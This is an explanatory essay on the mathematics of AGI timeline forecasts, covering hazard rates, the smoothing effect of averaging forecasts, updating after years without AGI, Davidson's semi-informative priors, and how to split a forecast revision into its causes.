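Kokotajlo's median inputs were a current speed-up of 2, a required speed-up of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months. These give 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. With fixed inputs, the model produces a single date, not a curve. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the AI Futures Project derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, moves the date to November 2027, and 7 months moves it to February 2029. The full model draws many sets of inputs at random and collects the resulting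 dates. The AI Futures Project warns that the median of those dates can differ significantly from the date that the median inputs give.

This smoothness reflects beliefs only about things the model includes. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought his model's results of 70% by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035 were too confident. He cut them to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for problems that nobody had thought of. He had to make this adjustment by judgment because the model could not calculate it.

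Uncertain delays are the last source of smoothness. Halstead used the model to simulate the wait between the Automated Coder and TED-AI, then capped it at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal chances. The caps allow for AI speeding up the design and production of hardware, which the model leaves out. He also gave each simulated future a 25% chance of having a minimum wait of six months, in case some steps in AI research can't be rushed. The caps are round numbers rather than precise estimates, but this should barely show in the final curve because the date of the Automated Coder varies so much between simulations.

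### Two spikes and a delay

An uncertain delay can flatten the forecast of the expert with two spikes. Suppose 2027 and 2031 are the dates when the last missing piece of AGI falls into place, and building a working system then takes 0, 1, 2 or 3 more years, with equal chances. The 40% on 2027 spreads evenly over 2027 to 2030, and the 40% on 2031 spreads evenly over 2031 to 2034, so each year from 2027 to 2034 gets 10%. The 20% after 2040 stays after 2040.

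| Year | Density, no delay | Hazard, no delay | Density, with delay | Hazard, with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 11% |
| 2029 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| 2030 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 14% |
| 2031 | 40% | 67% | 10% | 17% |
| 2032 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| 2033 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| 2034 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 33% |
| 2035 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Two spikes have become a flat 10 points a year for eight years. The largest jump in density falls from 40 points to 10, but the distribution is hardly any wider. Without the 20% after 2040, the standard deviation rises from 2.0 years to 2.3, and the median stays at 2031.

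The hazard is still far from flat. Each year has the same 10 points of probability, but the remaining probability shrinks, so the hazard climbs from 10% to 33%. It then drops to zero in 2035, because all the remaining probability lies after 2040. The expert expects either AGI by the end of 2034 or a long wait, but a reader who saw only the flat density might conclude that the expert has no view about timing.

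The spikes merge neatly because they are four years apart and there are four possible delays. If the delay could only be 0 or 1 year, the densities would be 20%, 20%, 0%, 0%, 20% and 20%, and both humps would still be visible. Uncertainty about the delay hides only features shorter than the range of possible delays.

### Reasons to expect a real break

The most detailed argument for an uneven curve concerns computing power. In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, estimated that the computing power of the largest AI training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. Most of this growth came from spending, which was rising about 2.35-fold a year. The rest came from cheaper computation, which was improving about 1.4-fold a year. On that trend, a system costing $22–28 billion in 2026 would be followed by one costing $140 billion in 2028 and one costing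 $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2030 system would probably not be built unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. Otherwise, growth would fall to the 1.4-fold a year that comes from cheaper computation. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, and developers would also be running out of natural text to train on.

How far this lowers the hazard depends on what drives progress. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains that Davidson treated AI research as a series of trials, each with some chance of producing AGI, and defined a trial in three ways: a calendar year, a 1% increase in the most computing power used to develop an AI system, or a 1% increase in the total years of work by researchers. If computing power grows 3.55-fold a year, there are about 127 computing trials a year; if it grows 1.4-fold,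 there are 34. If the chance per trial stays the same, slowing from the first rate to the second lowers a yearly hazard of 10% to about 2.8%. With calendar-year trials, the hazard doesn't fall.

Even a sharp drop in computing growth may not produce a sharp drop in the curve. In a reply to Nesov, one commenter expected progress to become obviously slower only around 2031 or 2032, because companies need time to learn how to use the computing power they already have. If a forecaster expects the hazard to fall from 10% to 2.8%, and thinks the fall is equally likely to come at the start of 2029, 2030, 2031 or 2032, their combined hazard declines by less than 2 percentage points a year.

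Like Nesov, another commenter expected a large slowdown, but thought that chip production and chip efficiency together could keep computing power growing 1.56-fold a year. The next 2,000-fold increase would then take 17 years instead of 22. They disagreed partly about the savings from cutting chip makers' profit margins, which Nesov replied would shorten the wait by less than three years.

The premise that funding will run out by about 2029 looks weaker than in 2025. AI companies earn far more, and a single $140 billion system no longer seems unaffordable given what the big technology companies plan to spend this year. Todd also notes that the four drivers of progress identified in early 2025 (initial training on large datasets, reinforcement learning, more computation per answer, and software that lets models work as agents) have all kept working so far.

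Nesov still expects a slowdown, but a more gradual one. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* (2026), a running series of notes, gives a rough path for the size of the largest practical models: 2 trillion parameters in 2025, 20 trillion in 2026, 200 trillion in 2028 and 2,000 trillion in 2032. Each tenfold increase takes twice as long as the one before. A forecaster who accepts that path should expect any effect on the hazard to be gradual, with no sudden drop in 2029.

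Lifland and Kokotajlo likewise expected computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, leaving aside AI that does research itself. That automation has the opposite effect and could cause an upward break in the curve. Once AI can do all the work of AI researchers, the hazard for TED-AI should rise quickly, whatever the calendar year.

A deliberate pause can also make the curve uneven. If the hazard were otherwise constant at 15%, a pause certain to stop progress throughout 2028 and 2029 would cut it to zero for those two years, and then it would jump back to 15%. If the same pause had only a 20% chance of happening, the hazard would dip to about 12% and then recover. The AI Futures Project's forecasts since August leave out this dip by design.

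A forecaster may also be unsure which of two accounts of what AGI requires is right. One answer in the LessWrong thread *To what extent is your AGI timeline bimodal or otherwise* describes a "bumpy" timeline. The possibility that ordinary progress in deep learning is enough creates a bump within about two decades. The possibility that AGI needs a major scientific breakthrough adds no second bump, because the breakthrough could come at any time. Uncertainty about the route to AGI can therefore produce a single bump and a long tail, even though the forecaster has two quite different futures in mind.

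### Two forecasts by people who expect obstacles

Nesov's 2025 forecast is a good test of whether an expected slowdown makes a curve uneven. Nesov gave a 10% chance of AGI in 2025–2027, 30% by about 2030 (including that 10%), another 50% in 2030–2045 and 20% later. The last three figures add up to 100%, so they are shares of the total probability, not hazards.

Halstead's August 2026 forecast for the Automated Coder was 10% by January 2027, 50% by January 2029, 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 and 90% by January 2050. This forecast is for a different milestone, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable.

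| Forecast | Period | Share of total | Average density per year | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesov, AGI | Mid-2025 to 2027 | 10% | 4% | 4% |
| | 2028–2030 | 20% | 6.7% | 8% |
| | 2031–2045 | 50% | 3.3% | 8% |
| Halstead, Automated Coder | 2027–2028 | 40% | 20% | 25% |
| | 2029 | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| | 2030–2034 | 20% | 4% | 13% |
| | 2035–2049 | 10% | 0.7% | 5% |

In Nesov's forecast, the average density halves after 2030 because less probability remains, not because of the computing slowdown. The hazard stays at 8% a year, and its only clear step is the rise after 2027.

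Nesov's stated median supports this reading. Spreading the 50% evenly over 2031–2045 would put the median in 2036, whereas a constant hazard of 8% puts it in 2034, the year Nesov gave. With that hazard, the density falls from about 6% in 2030 to just under 2% in 2045 without a break.

Nesov's forecast has a flat hazard despite assuming an abrupt slowdown in the growth of computing power, because Nesov also counted the extra time. The forecast allowed for another hundredfold increase in computing power by about 2030 and a thousandfold increase over the following 15 years. That works out at a 16% chance of AGI for each tenfold increase before 2030 and 34% for each one afterwards, provided AGI has not already arrived. Later increases take longer, which gives researchers and engineers more time to find whatever else is missing. The higher chance per increase happens to offset the slower growth,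 so the forecast matches what Davidson's calendar-year trials would give.

Halstead's hazard does fall, from 25% a year to 5%. Some of the drop may reflect an expected slowdown, but much of it could come from doubt about the model. If the model is right, the Automated Coder probably arrives soon, but if the model omits a serious obstacle, the wait could be very long. Mixing these two possibilities produces a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant in each, as with the 50% and 2% forecasters.

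### Did the curves of 2026 become smoother?

After all this averaging, a forecaster's later curves might be expected to be smoother than the earlier ones. Few forecasters make this easy to check, since histories of timelines usually show only medians. Under the April update from the AI Futures Project, one reader asked for a chart of how the whole distributions had changed. The published figures still allow a partial comparison:

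| Milestone and forecaster | Date of forecast | Chance of arrival | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | Early 2026 | 28% by January 2029 | About 10% |
| TED-AI, all the update's authors | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 31–57% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, Kokotajlo | August 2026 | 50% before 2029 | 21% |
| Superhuman AI Researcher, all the update's authors | November 2026 | Over 50% before 2028 | Over 44% |

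The project's curves became more concentrated during 2026. The second pair is the better comparison because both forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown. Before August, the project had been unclear about whether its forecasts assumed this. In less than three months, the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving per year of waiting more than doubled.

These figures don't give the largest jump between neighbouring years, but Kokotajlo's August forecast for the Automated Coder allows a rough estimate. He gave it a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Interpolating linearly between those points gives about 43% for 2027 and 17% for 2028, a drop of 26 points. Averaging in the forecasts of Halstead and Eli Lifland, whose medians were January 2029 and January 2030, cuts the drop to about 8 points. Averaging still smooths forecasts made on the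 same day, but it can't stop all of them from becoming sharper by the next update.

The Metaculus forecast for general AI did not become smoother either. Between early 2025 and July 2026, the period holding the middle half of its probability shrank from about 12 years to under 9. The average density rose from about 6% to 9% a year between the lower quartile and the median, and from about 3% to 4% between the median and the upper quartile. The hazard rose from roughly 10% to 14% in the first of these spans and from roughly 8% to 11% in the second. The gap between the two spans grew on both measures, but the change is small and partly follows from the shorter forecast wait. Quartiles also can't show single-year jumps, and Metaculus's input tool and averaging would mostly remove them anyway.

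A curve can also become sharper over time. A mixture is smooth because it averages many possibilities, and strong evidence can rule out most of them. If the expert with two spikes learned that the delay would be zero, the flat forecast of 10 points a year would turn back into spikes in 2027 and 2031.

Something similar happened in November, when Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures that matched a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up AI progress. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. In the remaining futures, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. Requiring them to match an estimate for May as well moved the median later, because the estimated speed-up had grown more slowly from May to November than it did in most of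 those futures. The forecasters weighed the result against several simpler extrapolations rather than simply adopting the February date.

Others can see the same evidence and keep a broader curve. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks some forecasters are overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a deliberate slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. One reason given for caution is that small changes in the rate of an exponential trend can move the date a lot. In the simple programming model, doubling times of 3.5 and 7 months give dates 15 months apart, and a few months of data may not be enough to tell which is right.

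## Updating when AGI has not arrived by a later date

If 2027 ends without AGI, a forecaster must redistribute the probability they gave to 2027 across later years and "never". Each of these outcomes becomes more likely than before, even if the forecaster has learned nothing else.

### Delete and divide

We can picture a distribution as 100 equally likely futures. For the invented forecaster from earlier, AGI arrives in 2027 in 10 of them, in 2028 in 27 and in 2029 in 21. If 2028 ends without AGI, the 37 futures where it arrives in 2027 or 2028 are ruled out, and 63 remain. AGI arrives in 2029 in 21 of those 63, so the chance of 2029 rises from 21% to 33%.

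The general rule is to delete the years that have passed and divide everything else by the survival probability S(t). For any later year u,

p(u | T > t) = p(u) / S(t)

F(u | T > t) = ( F(u) − F(t) ) / S(t)

where the vertical bar means "given that". Because everything is divided by the same number, the later years keep their proportions. 2029 was one and a half times as likely as 2030 before the update, and it still is. The probability of "never" goes up by the same factor, from 10% to 16%.

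Here is the rule applied to Kokotajlo's early 2026 distribution for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, divided by US presidential terms:

| Arrival | As of early 2026 | If not by January 2029 | If not by January 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before January 2029 | 28% | – | – |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 49% | – |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 18% | 35% |
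| Later or never | 24% | 33% | 65% |

If AGI has not arrived by January 2029, the median also moves, from December 2030 to early 2033. Of the original 100 points of probability, 72 remain, and the new median is the date by which half of those, 36, have been used up. The next presidential term accounts for 35, so the median falls just after it ends.

So a median that was between four and five years away in early 2026 would still be more than four years away after nearly three years without AGI. The mean wait may not shrink at all. Excluding the chance that AGI never arrives, if the arrivals after January 2037 come in 2050 on average, the mean wait is about nine years in both 2026 and 2029. If they come later on average, the mean wait is longer in 2029 than in 2026.

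Both medians come from the same curve, but someone who saw only the medians might accuse Kokotajlo of pushing back his forecast to avoid being wrong. A forecaster can avoid this accusation by publishing the second column along with the first, so that everyone knows in advance how the forecast would change if a few years passed without AGI.

The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues would change even more if the same milestone didn't arrive before 2028. Someone at the low end of their 35–65% range would multiply the probability of every later year by about 1.5, and someone at the high end by about 2.9.

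### Why waiting doesn't always bring AGI closer

Whether the remaining wait gets shorter depends on the hazard. These three invented forecasters all start with a median wait of about eight years:

| Forecaster's belief | Measure | At the start | After 5 quiet years | After 10 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hazard is 8% every year | Hazard | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| | Median wait | 8 years | 8 years | 8 years |
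| AGI needs two breakthroughs in a row | Hazard | 0% | 11% | 14% |
| | Median wait | 8 years | 5 years | 4 years |
| The hazard is either 20% or 2% | Hazard | 11% | 6.8% | 4.1% |
| | Median wait | 8 years | 19 years | 28 years |

With a level hazard, the median wait for AGI stays the same however much time passes. The first forecaster can say "about eight years" every January for decades without being inconsistent, though the repeated forecast will look absurd. Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve has a roughly level hazard, which is why three years without AGI barely shortened the median wait.

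The second forecaster thinks each breakthrough has a 20% chance per year once researchers can work on it. The second breakthrough can't come in the same year as the first, so AGI can't arrive in the first year. As time passes without AGI, it becomes more likely that the first breakthrough has happened and only one is left, so the hazard climbs towards 20%. This assumes nobody can tell whether the first breakthrough has happened. If everyone could see that it hadn't, the hazard would return to 0% and the wait to eight years.

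The third forecaster doesn't know how hard AGI is and gives equal chances to a yearly hazard of 20% and one of 2%. Five years without AGI would have a probability of 0.8⁵, or 33%, if the hazard were 20%, and 0.98⁵, or 90%, if it were 2%. The weight on the higher hazard therefore drops from 50% to 33 / (33 + 90), or 27%. The new overall hazard is

0.27 × 20% + 0.73 × 2% = 6.8%

After ten years without AGI, the weight on the higher hazard has fallen to 12% and the overall hazard to 4.1%. The overall hazard fell because the forecaster became more confident that AGI is hard, not because either possible hazard changed.

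Most people who forecast AGI are in both of the last two positions, because they think some work remains and don't know how much. The hazard in their forecasts should rise while the remaining steps are being completed, then fall if AGI is long overdue. A hazard that rises forever implies that AGI is almost certain to arrive eventually, but if the hazard falls from the start, next year is the most likely arrival year.

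### Learning from 64 years of failure

An analyst can consider more than two possible hazards. Pierre-Simon Laplace considered every value from 0% to 100% when he studied the problem of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, and Tom Davidson adapted his method to AGI in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). Davidson treats AI research as a series of trials that each have the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so every failed trial is evidence that the chance is low.

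The formula is easiest to derive by imagining some trials that took place before the real ones. Suppose v of these virtual trials succeeded, and let f be the chance that the first real trial succeeds. There must have been v/f virtual trials in total, because v successes out of v/f trials is a success rate of f. Then come n real trials, all of which fail. There have now been v/f + n trials, with v successes, so

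chance that the next trial succeeds = v / (v/f + n)

Here f represents how easy AGI seemed before anyone had tried to build it. The number of virtual successes, v, represents how firmly the forecaster held that opinion, so a larger v makes the estimate fall more slowly. The number of failures, n, depends on when serious work began and on what counts as a trial. (In formal terms, the forecaster starts with a beta distribution over the unknown chance, with parameters v and v/f − v.)

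In Epoch AI's example of the effect of v, if f is 1/100, a hundred failures reduce the estimate to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10. Davidson thought values of v between 0.5 and 1 were reasonable and mostly used 1.

Laplace's own rule sets v to 1 and f to 1/2. Counting each year after the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research is usually said to have begun, gives 64 failures by the end of 2020. The chance of AGI in 2021 is then 1/66, and the chance by the end of 2036 is 20%. But the rule also gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project. Its starting probability is far too high, and 64 failures aren't enough to correct for that.

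Laplace's rule also amounts to expecting that something will last about as long as it already has. Davidson points out in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* that nobody would expect this of a building that went up a month ago, because we know how long buildings usually last. Davidson therefore chose f by looking at comparable projects. Scientific fields have often achieved very ambitious goals within a few decades, which suggested at least a 5% chance of AGI in the first 50 years and an f of at least 1/1000. Technologies that transform all of work and society are much rarer. Davidson counted two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and took this rarity as a reason to keep f at or below 1/100.

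When v is 1, the chance of success in the next k trials is k / (1/f + n + k − 1), which gives these results:

| First-trial probability f | Chance of AGI in 2021 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 66 | 20% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 164 | 9% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's best guess) | 1 in 364 | 4% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,064 | 1.5% |

The forecast depends much more on f, the initial yearly chance of AGI, than on the years of failure. If f is 1/300, then 64 years without AGI lower the yearly chance by less than a fifth, because someone who thought AGI was that hard wouldn't have expected it by 2020. Davidson concluded that the failures are a good reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 above about 15%, but no reason to put it below 5%. Anyone with a much lower figure must have thought from the beginning that AGI would take centuries, or be relying on other evidence.

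A forecaster who is sure AGI won't arrive before some date can apply the same formula as if that date had already come. When Davidson ruled out AGI until the end of 2028, the chance of AGI by 2036 roughly halved. In the version with an f of 1/300, this is almost entirely because half of the 16 years are gone, as the yearly chance only falls from 1 in 364 to 1 in 372.

Davidson estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and about a 20% chance by 2100. The estimate combined three definitions of a trial, which gave 2036 probabilities of 4% for calendar years, 8% for growth in research work, and 15% for growth in computing power. Each definition started with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% went to AGI being impossible. Research work and computing power gave higher probabilities because both were growing quickly. The number of researchers in a field typically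 grows by about 4% a year, which Davidson counted as one trial, but the number of AI researchers was growing by 11% a year, or nearly three trials.

The 8% is an intentionally incomplete forecast. It leaves out how good AI systems are and how fast they are improving, so it is a worse guide than forecasts made in 2026 that use this evidence. It is more useful as an answer to people who think that decades of failed predictions show AGI can't be near.

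### What counts as a trial?

An obvious objection is that AI research isn't a series of trials. Nobody in 1957 had any chance of building AGI, so it seems wrong to count that year as a failed attempt with the same chance of success as 2020. Most inventions are impossible for a long period and then nearly inevitable for a short one. Ancient Greek inventors couldn't have made an electric light bulb, but by the time Thomas Edison made his, several other people had working designs. Edison's tests of one filament material after another did resemble a series of trials, but they came only at the very end of the bulb's development.

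The size of a trial is also arbitrary. Laplace's rule gives a 91% chance of AGI in the first ten years if each trial is a year, but 99% if each trial is a month. Davidson fixed this by choosing f to give a set probability of AGI over a fixed period. If that probability is 10% over the first 20 years, a forecaster who switches from years to months uses a smaller f, and the results hardly change. But this doesn't settle whether to define trials by calendar years or computing power, which gave 4% and 15% for the same question.

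Davidson replied to the main objection by arguing that the trials are only a convenient way to generate a distribution, and that the inputs matter more than the account of how AGI gets built. To test this, Davidson tried models in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In these models, the hazard starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, it is within a factor of two of the hazard in the simple model, because someone who doesn't know how many steps are left has to allow for the possibility that only one is.

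That is a reasonable defence of the model as a rough starting point. Davidson admitted that it was not conclusive, since the tests covered only a few kinds of step-by-step model. The defence also applies only to forecasters who have no idea how much work remains, and most forecasters in 2026 think they have some idea.

### How fast "never" should grow

A long wait should also make a forecaster less sure that AGI will ever come. Let c be the probability of "never", and let G(t) be the cumulative curve for the cases where AGI does arrive. If it has not arrived by date t, the chance that it is still to come is

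(1 − c)(1 − G(t)) / [ (1 − c)(1 − G(t)) + c ]

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that human-level AI will arrive eventually. If it does, the date follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. If it has not arrived by 2050, the forecaster can rule out the earlier half of the curve, which held 45 percentage points. That leaves 45 points on a later arrival and 10 on "never", so the probability that human-level AI will eventually arrive falls from 90% to 45 out of 55, or about 82%.

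| If AI has not arrived by | Chance that it ever will | Chance within the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 90% | 12% |
| 2040 | 88% | 36% |
| 2050 | 82% | 56% |
| 2060 | 59% | 50% |
| 2070 | 17% | 16% |

The chance that AGI will ever arrive can only fall as years pass without it, though at first it barely moves. In the table, the chance that it will arrive in the next ten years rises until the mid-2050s and then falls. A forecaster can therefore become more worried about the coming decade while becoming less sure that AGI will ever arrive.

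The drop to 17% comes mostly from the narrow bell curve. Forecasters who are more certain of the date have to lose confidence sooner that AGI will ever arrive. With a standard deviation of 17 years instead of ten, the chance in 2070 that AGI will ever arrive would still be 52%. With a constant hazard and an average wait of 50 years from 2000, it would be 69%.

A forecaster who reached 2070 without AI would probably doubt the bell curve before concluding that AI was impossible. It would be better to allow for that doubt from the start. Giving the constant-hazard curve a fifth of the probability that AI arrives raises the figure for 2070 from 17% to 38%.

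Suppose that in 1956 someone gave a 10% chance to AGI being impossible and otherwise accepted Davidson's model with an f of 1/300. After 64 failures, they should raise that chance to 12%. If they had used Laplace's f of 1/2 instead, they should raise it to 88%, because they would have been almost certain that AGI, if possible, would arrive by then.

### Checking a forecast for hidden beliefs

Assuming that AGI has not arrived by a later date, and updating the probabilities accordingly, is also a good way to check a forecast before any time has passed. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gives the probability of transformative AI as 10% by 2026, 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Readers soon began to scrutinize these figures, which are now four years old and serve only as an example.

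| Period | Share of total | Chance in the period, if not before | Average yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2026 | 10% | 10% | 2.6% |
| 2026 to 2030 | 5% | 6% | 1.4% |
| 2030 to 2036 | 20% | 24% | 4.4% |
| 2036 to 2040 | 15% | 23% | 6.4% |
| 2040 to 2050 | 10% | 20% | 2.2% |

The last row means that if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, Cotra would give it only a 20% chance of arriving in the following decade, down from 23% for the four years before. This is consistent with the laws of probability, since the cumulative figures never fall, but one commenter said that in this situation they would put the chance for the decade much higher.

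Cotra replied that she would probably change some numbers if she thought about them more, but that she wasn't sure the general shape was wrong. Spending on training AI was low in 2022 but rising quickly. If transformative AI still hadn't arrived by the 2040s or 2050s, developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training and would struggle to keep increasing that amount. Slower growth in spending would make success in any given year less likely.

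The commenter agreed that growth would slow at some point but objected to a sharp drop in the hazard in 2040, because that requires confidence that the slowdown will come almost exactly then. The commenter seems right that someone who thinks the slowdown could come at any time in the 2030s or 2040s should have a hazard that declines gradually.

Commenters also noticed the dip between 2026 and 2030. One called it unjustified and suggested 5% by 2026 instead of 10%. The hazard would then rise steadily, from about 1.3% to 2.7% to 4.4%. Another proposed keeping the 10% but moving its date to 2027 or 2028, which would also remove most of the dip.

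Not everyone agreed that the forecast needed fixing. One reply was that a bump before 2026 could make sense if the growth of computing power was near its limit. Another was that Cotra might have a real intuition behind the 10% by 2026, which would be lost if someone changed the number just to make the curve neater. The second reply is a fair warning, because this kind of check shows that two numbers fit together badly, but the forecaster still has to decide which to change.

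You can check any published forecast in a few minutes by working out the chance it implies for each period if AGI hasn't arrived before then, and asking whether you would really give that chance if the period were about to start. People often have clearer opinions about this question than about when AGI will arrive.

### A quiet year comes with an explanation

Cotra's figures also show how badly the rule can work by itself. Transformative AI did not arrive by 2026, so the rule is to delete the 10% chance assigned to that period and divide the rest by 0.9. That lowers the chance of arrival by 2040 from 50% to 44% and moves the median from 2040 to about 2045. Hardly anyone who followed AI over those four years would have added five years to their forecast for that reason, because they also saw what AI learned to do.

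The simple rule is correct only if the absence of AGI is the only thing the forecaster learns. In general, if E is everything they have observed, Bayes' rule gives

p(u | E) ∝ p(u) × P(E | T = u)

The last term is the probability of those observations if AGI arrives in year u. Delete-and-divide is the special case where this term is zero for past years and the same for every future year. But the probability of a benchmark result or a failed product usually depends on whether AGI is two years away or thirty.

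If AGI hasn't arrived by January 2029, we will know a great deal about why. AI may be doing most AI research, with only a few gaps left to fill, or progress may have stalled in 2027. Suppose these are the only two possibilities and are equally likely, and that the chance of AGI arriving in the next presidential term is 80% in the first case and 18% in the second. The average is 49%, which matches the result of conditioning Kokotajlo's early 2026 curve on AGI not arriving before 2029. That is the right estimate today, but forecasters in 2029 should use 80% or 18% instead, because they will know which case they are in.

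The pace of progress is an example of this extra information, and observing it changes the forecast long before the date in question has passed. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was at 65% of the scenario's pace. If that pace continued, superintelligence would arrive between late 2027 and mid-2029, before allowing for slower growth in computing power and human labour.

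A year without AGI should change a forecast differently if development was deliberately paused. Suppose our invented forecaster, who gave 10% to 2027 and 27% to 2028, assumed that nobody would slow development down. If 2027 passes normally without AGI, the chance for 2028 rises to 27 out of 90, or 30%. But if governments stop all progress for the whole of 2027, the year provides no evidence about whether the forecast was right, so the forecaster should move the entire curve one year later. The chance for 2028 is then 10%.

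The November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If 2028 begins without AI that matches top experts, critics can fairly count that against the forecasts if development went ahead at full speed, but much less fairly if the companies paused, as the forecasters urged.

### Being alive to notice

The survival probability S(t) is separate from humanity's survival, but the two are connected if AGI might kill everyone. Nobody would then be alive to notice its arrival, so a forecaster who sees no AGI may be seeing the only outcome a living person could observe. Some people argue that this makes years without AGI worthless as evidence. The general idea that observers underestimate dangers that would have prevented them from existing is called the "anthropic shadow".

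The forecaster who was unsure between a yearly hazard of 20% and one of 2% would ordinarily lower their estimate from 11% to 6.8% after five years without AGI. But if AGI would certainly kill everyone at once, the anthropic-shadow view holds that the estimate should stay at 11%, because any living forecaster was bound to have seen five years without AGI whichever hazard was correct.

Critics reply that the forecaster's survival is evidence about the hazard. The forecaster had a 90% chance of surviving if the hazard was 2% and only a 33% chance if it was 20%, so survival favours the lower number. A common analogy is a prisoner who survives a firing squad because all fifty expert marksmen miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other outcome, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. I find this argument hard to answer, and it supports the ordinary update.

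The dispute makes very little difference to AGI forecasts, because few people think AGI would certainly kill everyone before anyone noticed it. If AGI had a 10% chance of doing so, the hazard after five years without AGI would fall to 7.0% on the anthropic-shadow view and 6.8% on the ordinary view.

Another anthropic argument gives an earlier date. A comment under *Report on semi informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post of Davidson's summary, compares Laplace's rule to the astrophysicist Richard Gott's "Doomsday argument". Gott assumed that we are observing something at a random moment in its lifetime, so it has an even chance of lasting at least as long again. The commenter points out that people who think about AGI timelines aren't spread evenly over the years since 1956, because there are far more of them now. If their total number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, half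 of them will ask the question during the last doubling, so a person chosen at random from the whole group should expect AGI within about one doubling.

But people would have reached the same conclusion in 1970, in 1990, or at any other time when the field was growing, and they would have been wrong. The result also depends on who counts as an observer, and nobody has a principled way to decide that. Finally, interest in AGI has grown largely because AI has improved, so a forecaster who has already accounted for that improvement would be counting much of the same evidence twice.

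## Why a forecast moved: new evidence, passing time or a changed question

During 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later by about three and a half years. By November 2026, he and his colleagues thought AI might match top human experts before 2028. You can't tell from the dates alone why the forecasts moved. A published forecast can move for any of four reasons: time has passed, new evidence has come in, the milestone or method has changed, or different people are forecasting. You can usually estimate roughly how much each contributed.

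### Splitting a change into its parts

Start with one number that both forecasts contain or imply, such as the probability of AGI by the end of 2030. Then change one thing at a time:

1. Take the old forecast, delete the period that has passed without AGI, and divide the rest by the survival probability. The difference is the effect of the calendar.
2. Find what the same people, using the same method, now think about the same milestone. The further difference is new evidence, including any rethinking of old evidence.
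3. Find what those people think about the new milestone, or what the new method gives.
4. Add the forecasters who have joined and remove those who have left.

Suppose four forecasters give AGI, on average, a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, including a 5% chance of arriving in the first year. The year passes without AGI, and they publish a new figure of 52%. But they have also switched to an easier milestone and added a fifth forecaster, who says 60%.

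| Step | Chance by the end of 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Old forecast | 40% | – |
| After a year without AGI | 37% | −3 |
| Same four people, same milestone, today | 44% | +7 |
| Same four people, easier milestone | 50% | +6 |
| With the fifth forecaster | 52% | +2 |

The headline forecast rose by 12 points, of which 7 came from new evidence. Subtracting the effects of the milestone and the newcomer, but not the effect of passing time, would attribute only 4 points to new evidence.

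Forecasters omit the third row more often than any other. Without it, nobody can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of the changed question, and an outsider can at best give a range. People who use a model can work out the missing row by running the old model on the new data.

Time passing without AGI can only lower the probability that it arrives by a fixed date and push the median arrival date later. So if a median has moved earlier, we can rule out passing time as the cause without doing any arithmetic.

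### Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, including 10% in the coming year. If AGI arrives that year, the 50% becomes 100%. If it doesn't, and nothing else happens, the 50% becomes 40 out of 90, or 44.4%. Weighting each result by its chance of happening gives

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 44.4% = 50%

This holds for any kind of news. If 50 out of 100 equally likely futures have AGI by 2030, grouping the 100 by what happens next year doesn't change that number. A forecaster who expects next year's probability to be 60%, averaged over everything they might learn by then, already has a reason to say 60% today.

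The rule allows revisions in one direction to be more common than in the other. This forecaster has a 90% chance of coming down by 5.6 points and a 10% chance of going up by 50. A consistent forecaster will therefore usually lower the probability a little each year and move the median later, so a median that slips after quiet years isn't in itself a sign of error. Repeated slips larger than the passage of time accounts for are suspicious, because the forecaster could have predicted them.

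If a forecaster gave probability a to AGI arriving in a period that has now passed without it, passing time alone moves the median to the date at which the old cumulative probability reached 50% + a/2.

### Kokotajlo's median in 2025

In January 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027, which the AI Futures Project treats as mid-2027. By January 2026 his median had moved about 41 months later, to December 2030.

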